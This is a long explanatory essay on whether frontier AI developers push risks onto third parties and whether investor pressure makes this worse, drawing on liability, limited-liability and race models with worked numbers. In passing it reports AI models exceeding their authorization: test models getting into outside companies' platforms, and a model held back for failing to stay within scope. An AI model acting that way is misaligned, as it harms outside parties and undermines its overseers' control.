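# Do AI companies push costs and risks onto others, and does investor pressure make it worse?

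## The argument, and what would have to be true for it to hold

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. Factory smoke is the usual example. The economist Arthur Pigou analysed such costs in 1920, though he did not use the word "externality" (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*). Critics of the AI industry apply the idea to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They argue that a developer keeps most of the profit from a model, while much of the harm it may do falls on people who neither bought it nor own shares in the company. They conclude that a company seeking profit, with investors pressing for more, will spend too little on preventing harm to others, especially rare catastrophes whose damage would exceed what any company could pay.

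A release in November 2026 has the structure these critics describe. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to a model that specialises in finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI rated it "Critical" under its safety framework, the published policy that ties model capabilities to safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises that level as one at which a model could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm. OpenAI said the model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel of Linux, an operating system that runs on servers worldwide, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI earns money and standing from the day of release. If a customer misused the model, or a thief copied it, most of the loss would fall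 on the hospitals, banks and households that run the software, which had no part in the sale. They may also benefit from the release, because OpenAI sent 304 critical findings to the Linux maintainers with proposed patches. OpenAI also gave up some sales by vetting customers. The release therefore doesn't prove recklessness, but it is a clear case of gains and losses falling on different people.

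Suppose that one more month of testing would lower the probability of a serious accident by d and reduce the company's profit by R, and that the accident would cost the company K and everyone else H. A company that considers only profit will wait if d × K is greater than R. Counting everyone, waiting is worthwhile if d × (K + H) is greater than R + U, where U is what users lose by going a month without the model, beyond what they would have paid for it. A company internalises a cost when it bears, or is made to bear, a cost that would otherwise fall on others. A rule that charged the company for H would therefore move its decision towards caution. But the company also ignores U, which favours releasing sooner, so a company that captures little of the benefit it creates may be too slow as well as too careless. Tail risk, a low-probability outcome whose losses are far larger than ordinary ones,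 is the case in which d is tiny and H enormous. In most months no accident happens, so a company that skips the test usually sees only that it saved R.

### Who bears the harm, and who can punish it

Harm to customers is the easiest to price. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, imagines travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer their clients. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so it will pay for a safer model or train one on its own data. Such a customer notices the fault, knows who supplied the product and can stop paying. Developers do face this threat. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in its share prospectus that many customers have no long-term contract and can leave at any time (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

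Third parties harmed by an AI product have no contract to cancel. Someone whose face appears in a faked intimate image never bought the image generator, and the person who did buy it got what he wanted. The same holds for the victim of a cyberattack that a model made cheaper. In 2026, test versions of leading developers' models got into the online platforms of outside companies that had bought nothing. Job loss is a less clear case. Faivre and Cen do not count a worker being replaced by a machine as an externality in itself, because people also lose jobs through ordinary competition. They look instead at wider effects, such as a fall in the value of the same skills across many occupations at once.

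Most costs to local communities come from data centres. A utility builds power lines and plants for the demand it expects. If the data centres then use less, the utility may, with the regulator's approval, spread the unrecovered cost over all its customers, including households whose use has not changed. Those households cannot punish the developer, because the people who use its models live elsewhere. Ohio's regulator has tried to make the companies bear this cost by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to twelve years, even if they use less.

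In the extreme case, a catastrophe, buyers cannot react before it happens, and afterwards there may be no company left to boycott or sue. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report that the 272 experts they surveyed named users and the general public as most exposed to AI risks, and developers and governance bodies as most responsible for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch misaligns incentives.

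### Four claims

The argument joins four claims that evidence can test separately:

1. Much of the harm falls on outsiders.
2. The company does not pay for it, whether through damages, insurance premiums, taxes, fines or lost custom.
3. Investors press for choices that increase it.
4. Companies give way to that pressure.

When a company harms outsiders and does not pay for it, that harm is an externality whether or not the company has investors. A laboratory owned entirely by its founders or by a state would also be tempted to leave others to bear the harm. The further claim is that outside investment makes a company less careful than it would otherwise be, and this could be false even if the externality is large. An investor with shares across the whole economy also owns shares in the businesses that a cyberattack would hit, and so might prefer caution. Founders who control the votes might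 ignore other shareholders. Where customers will pay for safety, pressure for profit might even make a company more careful.

The choice of remedy depends on which claims hold. If outsiders bear the loss and investors make little difference, a law that makes companies pay for the harm they cause addresses the cause of the problem, while changing who elects the directors does not. If managers would be careful without pressure from investors, control of the board matters much more.

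### How developers are financed

Developing a frontier model takes more money than a young company can earn. Bengio and colleagues put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars and find that such costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. In a venture round, private investors buy new shares at a negotiated price and hope to sell them later for more. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one such round in March 2026. By November, it was raising more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A company that must keep raising money has reason to please its investors even if they have no votes, because they can decline to invest in the next round.

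Cloud companies both invest in AI companies and supply them with computing capacity. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes (loans that turn into shares), which are now becoming non-voting shares, according to the Amazon filings cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The filings also record a credit line that opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and an option to invest up to $5 billion more. Amazon therefore gains from Anthropic's growth as both an owner and a seller. Google and Meta pay for their AI models largely out of the parent company's other business, so investor pressure comes through the parent's shareholders. Public shares are the newest source of funding. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, and a private placement raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put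 humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

Compute commitments, which are contracts to buy computing capacity for years ahead, work more like debt than shares. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed roughly $500 billion of commitments that it cannot cancel, including $110 billion to Amazon, $114.5 billion to Google and $120.5 billion to a subsidiary of SpaceX. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. At that rate the commitments equal about fifteen years of revenue, although revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year and some of the contracts run for ten years. Payments this large push a company to sell more, and sooner, even if no shareholder asks for it, so evidence about investors alone covers only part of the financial pressure.

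Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic's purpose includes the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". This legal structure allows directors to put safety ahead of some profit, but it does not specify how much profit they should give up, and it does not by itself make the company pay anyone it harms.

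### Where the positions part

Bengio and colleagues, in a report that more than 100 experts contributed to at the request of governments, treat the problem as a market failure. They write that private actors have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Courts might make up for these weak incentives, but an injured person would have to trace the harm to a particular design choice, along a chain of developer, application builder, deployer and user, without seeing the developer's internal records. Bengio and colleagues say only that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch, and that it remains uncertain whether existing liability law is adequate. Their argument does not rely on shareholders, so it supports the claims that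 outsiders bear the harm and that companies do not fully pay for it, but leaves the claims about investors open.

Robert Armstrong goes much further in *AI companies are just companies*, an April 2026 column in the Financial Times. When profit conflicts with a company's principles, he writes, "profit will win every time." He argues that investors expect high returns, that the industry will soon need more of their money, and that they will push aside an executive who is too cautious. Armstrong does not regret this. He thinks that profit and the common good usually coincide, and that when they conflict, liability law should put investors' own money at stake.

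Armstrong's argument is easy to refute as a universal claim, and its mechanism fits some companies badly. Anthropic's co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, so public shareholders cannot sack its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, argues that the listing will still make the company answer to its shareholders first. But he also quotes the law professor Ann Lipton, who says that the founders and the company's independent trustees hold the power, and that outsiders can only trust them or not. Armstrong can still argue that, whoever holds the votes, a company that owes hundreds of billions for computing cannot stay cautious for long if caution costs it revenue.

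Others hold that much of the incentive for safety already exists. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can control and understand, so safety helps sales. Tsoy's mathematical model partly supports this. In the model, one provider supplies several competing businesses. Those businesses invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's joint profit, because each gains an advantage over its rivals by having fewer accidents. The provider may still invest too little, because its fees return only part of what its safety work is worth to the businesses.

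Developers also risk their own lives, which gives them a real reason for care. In the terms used above, a founder who expects to die in a catastrophe counts that loss in K, but K remains a very small part of K + H. A founder who believes that a rival will build the same system anyway has even less reason to hold back. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and warned that some people who work on AI think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. If he is right, fear for their own lives is not always enough to stop people from working on AI.

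Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, sets out the opposing case that developers create far more value than they capture, and that heavy liability would make useful things such as free access for students too expensive to offer. This argument relies on U again, and it weakens any inference from "the company does not pay for all the harm" to "the company does too much".

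### What each kind of evidence can show

A single decision is rarely enough to distinguish between these positions. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization". The company could have been acting on principle or protecting its profits, since a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and it released a successor within about two months. Case histories can establish who knew what and in which order, but they rarely show what the company would have done under different owners. Writers also tend to choose the dramatic cases.

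Economic models, by contrast, isolate a cause completely, but only under assumptions that may not hold. Tsoy's model assigns every accident cost to the businesses that use the AI and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it can show how competition affects harm to customers but not harm to third parties. Natural experiments in other industries, where ownership or liability changed for reasons unrelated to safety, come closest to showing that investor pressure caused harm in real companies. The inference from nursing homes or oil wells to AI is weak, however. Controlled experiments that assign profit goals at random give clear proof of causation, but the stakes are small and the people or AI systems being tested are not running a company.

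Measured costs are direct evidence of who pays, though even an electricity bill is hard to divide between AI and other uses of the same data centre, and nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe before it happens. Company documents establish legal rights and debts. Their risk warnings are weaker evidence, because a company lists risks in a prospectus partly to protect itself against later lawsuits. Anthropic's statement that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" does not commit it to any particular safeguard. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to lose, which is K, not H, and shareholder votes provide little evidence where founders hold the majority.

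Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures are averages of opinion, not measured frequencies, and that small changes in the wording of the scale could move a risk above or below 10 per cent.

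## Economic theory: a company that cannot lose more than it owns

People who are harmed can sue, so a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. That reason weakens when the harm could exceed what the company owns. Shavell (1986) formally analyzed this case in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Someone who owns $30,000 and causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, so he has no financial reason to care about the other $70,000. A party does not have to be poor to be judgment-proof. Shavell's business example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

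Let p be the probability of harm that a decision adds, V the company's worth and H, as before, the harm to others. Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. A company that could always pay would therefore weigh p × H against its gain. A company that can lose no more than V weighs p × min(H, V), where min(H, V) is the smaller of H and V. When H is less than V, the two amounts are equal and strict liability works as intended. Once H exceeds V, any further increase in harm adds nothing to the company's expected cost.

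### A worked example

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, somewhat less than the valuation at which OpenAI was raising money in November 2026. It can ship a model now or finish its safety tests first. Shipping now earns an extra $20 billion and adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that costs other people $10 trillion.

- Expected loss to others: 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion.
- Expected loss to the company: 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

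The company ships, because $20 billion is more than $10 billion. Counting everyone's gains and losses, shipping early would be worthwhile only if users gained more than $80 billion from having the model sooner. The figures are invented, but the result holds whenever the gain from shipping lies between p × V and p × H, here between $10 billion and $100 billion.

Even if a court awarded the victims the whole company, they would still have $9 trillion of unpaid losses. In practice, they would collect less than V. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that the assets of AI start-ups are mostly algorithms, brands and skilled staff. Such assets are hard to sell after a bankruptcy, and the staff can leave.

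Courts must also find out who caused the harm. If they can trace only 30 per cent of accidents to their source, the company's expected loss falls to 30% × $10 billion = $3 billion. Suppose instead that every accident reached a court but the victims could prove only 30 per cent of their losses. They would claim $3 trillion, still three times what the company is worth, so its expected loss would stay at $10 billion. A company this exposed therefore gains much from avoiding lawsuits, but a 70 per cent cut in damages doesn't help it. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) distinguishes injurers who cannot pay from injurers whom victims never sue.

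### How much care the company takes

Shavell also studied how careful a company is once it has decided to go ahead. Suppose a safeguard costs $6 billion and halves the risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which reduces the expected harm to other people by $50 billion. Under strict liability, the safeguard reduces the company's own expected losses by only $5 billion, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. The company therefore does not pay for the safeguard.

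Under a negligence rule, by contrast, the company buys the safeguard. It pays only if it failed to take proper care, so the safeguard frees it from all liability and saves it the full $10 billion. For this reason, Shavell finds the shortage of care less severe under negligence than under strict liability. But a company that has taken proper care pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it ships even though the expected loss to others is still $50 billion. To apply the rule, a court must also know what proper care is, and Trout describes standards in the frontier AI industry as still very much in flux.

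Companies in this position have little reason to insure. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be $100 billion, $90 billion of which would pay for losses the company could otherwise leave to the victims. Shavell proves that a judgment-proof party that cares only about its average financial result will buy no cover.

The limit on losses can also encourage safety spending. If an accident could take everything a company owns, safety spending is slightly cheaper than it looks, because victims could have claimed that money after an accident. Trout, who discusses this objection, adds that the effect is smaller when accidents are rarer. A 1 per cent risk makes safety spending at most 1 per cent cheaper.

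### Which developers are judgment-proof

In Shavell's model, a party with very few assets takes no care under strict liability, and above that level care rises with wealth. The problem of too little care is therefore clearest in small companies. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies the argument to AI legal services, which early-stage companies with limited funds often provide. A customer who receives ruinous advice may find that the provider limited its liability by contract and could not have paid anyway.

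Whether a large AI developer could pay for the harm it causes depends on the size of the harm. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, asked which developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers cover for one company. He thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could and that many start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $300 billion and $60 billion. Both have since become far more valuable, so a $20 billion liability would be much less likely to bankrupt either. However, all of these companies would be judgment-proof against a liability of $10 trillion.

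Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is probably not the industry's main problem. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence matter more. His argument relies on intuition, and these sums are far smaller than the worst harms. Still, he identifies a weakness in the theory, which assumes that decision-makers compare expected gains and losses correctly. A founder who believes the risk is zero will release a product however much the law would make him pay for an accident. Shavell (2005) also notes that his later model describes individuals, and that many but not all of its conclusions should carry over to firms.

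### Why owners may prefer the riskier project

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. The usual defence of this rule is that few people would finance new businesses if they could lose their homes when one failed. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a special kind of company through which AI agents would act, describes ordinary limited liability as a subsidy to entrepreneurship. It also points out that several legal doctrines let courts hold owners liable despite this rule when their company causes harm.

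The rule affects which risks owners want to take, as Jensen and Meckling (1976) showed for companies with debts. Shareholders of an indebted company can repay the lenders and keep the company, or walk away if it is worth less than it owes. This is like holding a call option, which is a right to buy something later at a fixed price. Wider swings in the company's value make that option more valuable, because shareholders collect the gains, while lenders absorb losses that leave the company unable to repay them.

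Suppose that a company owes $100 million and must choose between two projects of equal cost. The safe project is certain to leave the company with assets worth $110 million. The risky one has equal chances of leaving it with assets worth $200 million or nothing, for an average of $100 million.

| | Safe project | Risky project (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $110 million | $100 million |
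| Lenders receive | $100 million | $50 million |
| Shareholders receive | $10 million | $50 million |

The risky project destroys $10 million of value, but the shareholders gain $40 million because the lenders lose $50 million. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can lose only a small stake of their own.

Lenders foresee the temptation and can protect themselves by paying less for the company's bonds, restricting what it may do and demanding audited accounts. Jensen and Meckling conclude that the owners then bear the cost of the temptation, and so have a reason to limit their own conduct in advance. People harmed by an AI accident cannot protect themselves in these ways, because they become creditors only when the accident happens, without having agreed to a price or set any conditions.

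The option view also explains why liability is a weak deterrent to rare, extreme harms. A 10 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion both cost other people $100 billion on average. The developer in the example would expect to lose $100 billion from the first but only $10 billion from the second, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Liability therefore gives it a reason to prefer a design that rarely fails but does enormous harm when it does over one that fails more often and does less harm each time.

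When a company is worth far more than it owes, its shareholders have a lot to lose, so they have good reason to be careful about harms the company could pay for in full. Gambling becomes more tempting as the company approaches failure. If a developer's revenue fell well short of its compute commitments, its shareholders would have little left to protect and might accept a gamble they would have refused a year earlier.

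### Managers who leave and governments that step in

Managers, rather than shareholders, usually decide whether to release a product. Trout notes that managers stay in their posts for only a few years and must answer to investors every quarter, which makes it hard to hold them to account for very rare accidents. Suppose that the 1 per cent risk in the example is spread evenly over ten years and that the chief executive will leave after three. The company gains $20 billion during her tenure, but only $3 billion of its expected $10 billion loss falls in those three years.

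A short time horizon does less damage when buyers can see the danger. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who normally favours free markets, gives the example of a homeowner whose roof will fail in ten years. He may repair it even if he plans to sell this year, since a sound roof raises the price. Similarly, if investors could see the extra risk in a model, the share price would fall on the day of release, which would hurt the chief executive. Investors usually cannot see that risk, because test results and security arrangements are internal to the company.

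A government rescue would reduce the company's expected loss further. Trout thinks this would require a disaster large enough to force the state to respond, in an industry the state considers too important to lose. If shareholders expected a rescue to preserve half their company's value, their expected loss in the example would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion. A rescue that kept the computers running but wiped out the shareholders would not reduce their expected loss, although it would make lenders and suppliers less watchful.

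Governments can also help companies less directly, by paying for emergency services, compensating victims or offering favourable contracts. Trout found little sign of such help after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010, though the companies did rely on government emergency services and funds at first. He adds that an AI disaster might instead provoke harsh regulation, and the more likely that is, the less a developer can count on a government rescue.

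### How fast a new technology should spread

The example treats shipping as a single decision. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) instead models how fast a whole economy adopts a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns over time how large the danger is. Waiting itself therefore has value, because a business that has not yet adopted the technology can still decide not to.

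In their model, the best path is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Businesses that do not bear all of the damage depart from the best path because they count the whole benefit of adopting early but only part of the risk. A single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough, since the same technology may do much more harm in one sector than in another.

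These results hold whenever businesses pay for less than the full damage they cause, even if no company is judgment-proof and no shareholder is impatient. The model therefore supports the claim that companies rush when they don't pay for all the harm they cause, but it doesn't show whether investors make them rush more.

### An investor who also owns the victims

The calculations so far assume that shareholders own only the developer. The result can be different for a diversified investor, who owns shares across the whole economy. Suppose a fund owns 7 per cent of the developer and 7 per cent of every other listed company. Its share of the $20 billion gain is $1.4 billion. If $4 trillion of the $10 trillion of harm falls on other listed companies, and the developer loses its own $1 trillion, the companies in the fund's portfolio would lose $5 trillion in an accident. The fund's expected loss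 is $5 trillion × 1% × 7% = $3.5 billion, which is more than its share of the gain, so it should want the developer to wait.

The size of the fund does not affect this answer, because the 7 per cent multiplies both the gain and the loss. But the answer does depend on the fund owning as large a share of the victims as of the developer. An investor with 7 per cent of the developer and only 1 per cent of everything else would gain $1.4 billion from shipping and expect to lose $1.1 billion, and so would want to ship. Founders, employees and venture investors with most of their money in AI are closer to this investor's position. In this theory, whether investors press for risk therefore depends on what else they own.

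Diversification is also a poor substitute for liability. In the example, $6 trillion of the harm falls on households, governments and unlisted businesses, and this harm does not affect the value of the fund's portfolio. The fund would side with the developer if less than $1 trillion of the harm fell on other listed companies, or if those companies stood to gain more than $30 billion from using the model sooner.

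A fund that should prefer delay may still do nothing about it, for several reasons:

- **Fees.** The money belongs to the fund's clients. Delay is worth $2.1 billion to them, but a manager who charges 0.1 per cent a year would earn only about $2 million a year more from it, and would bear the whole cost of investigating the model and confronting the company. Every other shareholder would benefit without paying.
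- **Comparison with rivals.** Clients judge a fund against similar funds. A loss that hits all of them equally does not make any one manager look bad.
- **Votes.** Outside shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, and OpenAI is still private, so an ordinary index fund cannot buy its shares on an exchange.
- **Information.** The fund prefers delay only if it thinks the added risk is above 0.4 per cent. An outsider can hardly tell 0.4 per cent from 1 per cent.

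The fund would also have to persuade rival developers to wait, since otherwise one of them might release a similar model first.

### When nobody is left to sue

No company could be held liable for human extinction, because no victims or courts would be left. The usual alternatives to liability, bargaining and government action, would also be hard to use. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* describes how neighbours can bargain with a noisy bakery, while air pollution across a city needs a government and pollution across the world needs many governments to agree. According to the essay, extinction risk from AI is even harder to address, because people disagree about whether the danger exists and when it would arrive.

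Decision-makers' fear for their own lives also cannot fully replace liability. In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace imagines someone who must either deploy the largest model yet or call off the project, and who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this model is the dangerous one. He values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as his career. Calling off the project would badly damage his career and save, on average, 1 per cent of the future. If calling it off would end his career, he would do so only if he valued the future more than a hundred times as much as his career.

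*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) gives an example that seems to point the other way. A taxi driver proposes to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing you and your family. Any sane passenger would refuse. Personal fear should likewise restrain a founder when the danger is large and immediate. If he owned 5 per cent of the developer in the worked example, shipping would earn him $1 billion. A 1 per cent chance of death would be worth taking for that sum only if he valued his own life at less than $100 billion. A founder who is already very rich may well decline, since another billion would change little for him.

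Fear of dying restrains a founder much less when the probability is small. Almost anyone would accept a one-in-a-million risk to their own life for a billion dollars. Yet Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this figure deserves serious weight, though he does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Small risks also add up over repeated releases. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development because AI might save humanity from other dangers. If each release separately carried that risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases. Grace adds that the harm may come decades after the decision, when the people who made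 it will already have enjoyed most of the benefits.

One reader of *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* objected that its argument explains employees better than their bosses. An employee who resigns is replaced and changes little, but a chief executive controls the company's resources, so it is unclear why one who values survival and believes the danger is near would continue. Häggström rules out ignorance, since Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both spoken publicly of the risk. He suggests that they continue because they think someone else would build the technology anyway, believe humanity is better off if their own company gets there first, are confident of solving the safety problem in time, and face short-term company and market incentives. He admits that he is speculating about their motives. If he is right, only the last reason has much to do with investors.

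## Economic theory: when competition weakens safety and when it rewards it

A developer who believes a rival would build the same system anyway may expect that caution would achieve little and lose them the lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. In other economic models, which describe different harms, competition makes companies more careful.

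### A race with one winner

In the race model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level, so the losers' precautions don't affect the risk.

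Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team therefore does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning rather than losing is worth e × s. But with n equal teams, it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds to its own risk. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ ÷ (e × n). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams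 choose complete safety.

With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would take full precautions. Five teams would choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
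| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% |

In these examples, teams are less careful when they know more about one another. When everyone's capability is public, the longer the leader's lead, the more careful it can be without being overtaken. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and e = 1, so losing is worth nothing to either team. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by dropping to just under 0.2. It would do so, because an almost 20 per cent chance of success is better than losing. The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the second team would have to abandon safety altogether to catch up. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent.

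More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 10 and e = 1, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The alarming figures depend heavily on e. A founder who expects a disaster to kill him should consider it far worse than a rival's success, which puts e well below 1. In the last column of the table, where losing is only a tenth as bad as a disaster, the risk with five fully informed teams falls from 67 to 12 per cent, which is still a very high chance of catastrophe.

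The teams in this model have no shareholders, and the model does not include harm to outsiders. Each team would itself suffer from the disaster, yet it still cuts corners to take the prize from a rival. Competition alone could therefore make a state laboratory or a charity careless. But the model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, all of which can make care profitable. It also assumes that precautions only slow a team down and that the race happens only once.

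### Why other industries do not race to the bottom

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, add these missing incentives in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They begin with ordinary products, where companies have three financial reasons to be careful: buyers pay less for a product they know to be dangerous, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not compete by skipping safety tests. In their view, the most plausible explanation is that these pressures already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

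They expect all three pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and relying on accidents to reveal the danger works poorly if one accident could be irreversible. Developers and regulators may misjudge the risk too. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, are too diffuse for a court to blame on one company. A developer can also move to a country with looser rules. If progress made a sudden leap, a company might gain an overwhelming advantage before customers or courts could react.

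Competition can then create a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. Imagine two developers with these profits:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | $8 billion | $1 billion |
| Developer cuts corners | $10 billion | $3 billion |

Cutting corners earns a developer $2 billion more whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut corners and earn $3 billion each, when they could have earned $8 billion each by taking care. Complete trust would not help, because even if a developer were certain that its rival would take care, it would still earn more by cutting corners. A $3 billion fine for cutting corners would lead both companies to take care, and both would earn more than they did without the fine. This is one reason a company might sincerely ask for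 regulation that also binds its rivals.

Damage to reputation works differently from a fine if customers punish only a company that is visibly worse than its rival. If that damage is $4 billion, a developer that cuts corners alone earns $6 billion, and care is the better choice only if the developer thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful too. Trust and evidence of what the rival is doing therefore matter. Askell and colleagues point out that repeated dealings also help, because a company that cheats can expect its rival to retaliate later.

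This analysis applies only if the companies would be better off when all of them are careful. If almost all the harm falls on outsiders, companies may profit most when they all cut corners, and more trust between them would not protect anyone else. Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies want risks closer to the level best for society. They treat pure profit-seeking as a worst case, since the people who run and finance companies also care about what their products do.

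They are also unsure that being first is worth much. A later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business research finds that these advantages often outweigh those of moving first. If that holds for AI, the pressure to rush is weaker than the race model implies. They also doubt that the race must have an end point, and think a continuing contest to stay ahead is better grounded than a single sudden victory.

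### One supplier and its competing clients

Tsoy's model, in which one AI provider serves several competing businesses, shows how the market can reward care. The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. It bargains with each client separately over the fee.
3. Each client decides whether to add safety training of its own.
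4. The clients decide how much to sell.

A client adds safety training until the total reaches the level where the last dollar spent saves it only a dollar. The provider's training counts towards that total, so if the provider does a little more, clients do that much less. The total rises only once the provider's own training exceeds the level at which clients would stop.

Each client sets a high target because fewer accidents help it take sales from its rivals. If there are five clients, their products are partial substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, the formulas give each client a target about 53 per cent above the level that would maximise joint profit.

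This does not mean the clients are too careful, because when Tsoy also counts what consumers gain from buying the products, the target in this example is about 3 per cent too low. Even that calculation does not directly include the harm accidents do to consumers.

Adding competitors can also reduce the care each one takes. In the same example, going from two clients to five lowers each client's target by about 17 per cent, because each sells less and so gains less from safety training. Competing clients nonetheless spend more on this training than they would if they coordinated for profit.

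A provider may not do safety work that benefits the whole industry if it can't charge clients enough for it. Suppose safety training would cost the provider $6 million and save ten clients $1 million each, a net gain of $4 million for the industry. If the provider can bargain for only half of each client's saving, its fees rise by $5 million and it loses $1 million, so it does not do the training. The clients would contribute more if they acted together, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has made its decision. With twenty clients, fees would rise by $10 million and the training would be profitable. A provider with many customers may therefore invest heavily in safety even though it captures only part of the benefit. Tsoy also finds that providers invest more when clients pay by subscription than when they pay per use, because per-use fees raise the cost of every sale and leave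 less profit to share.

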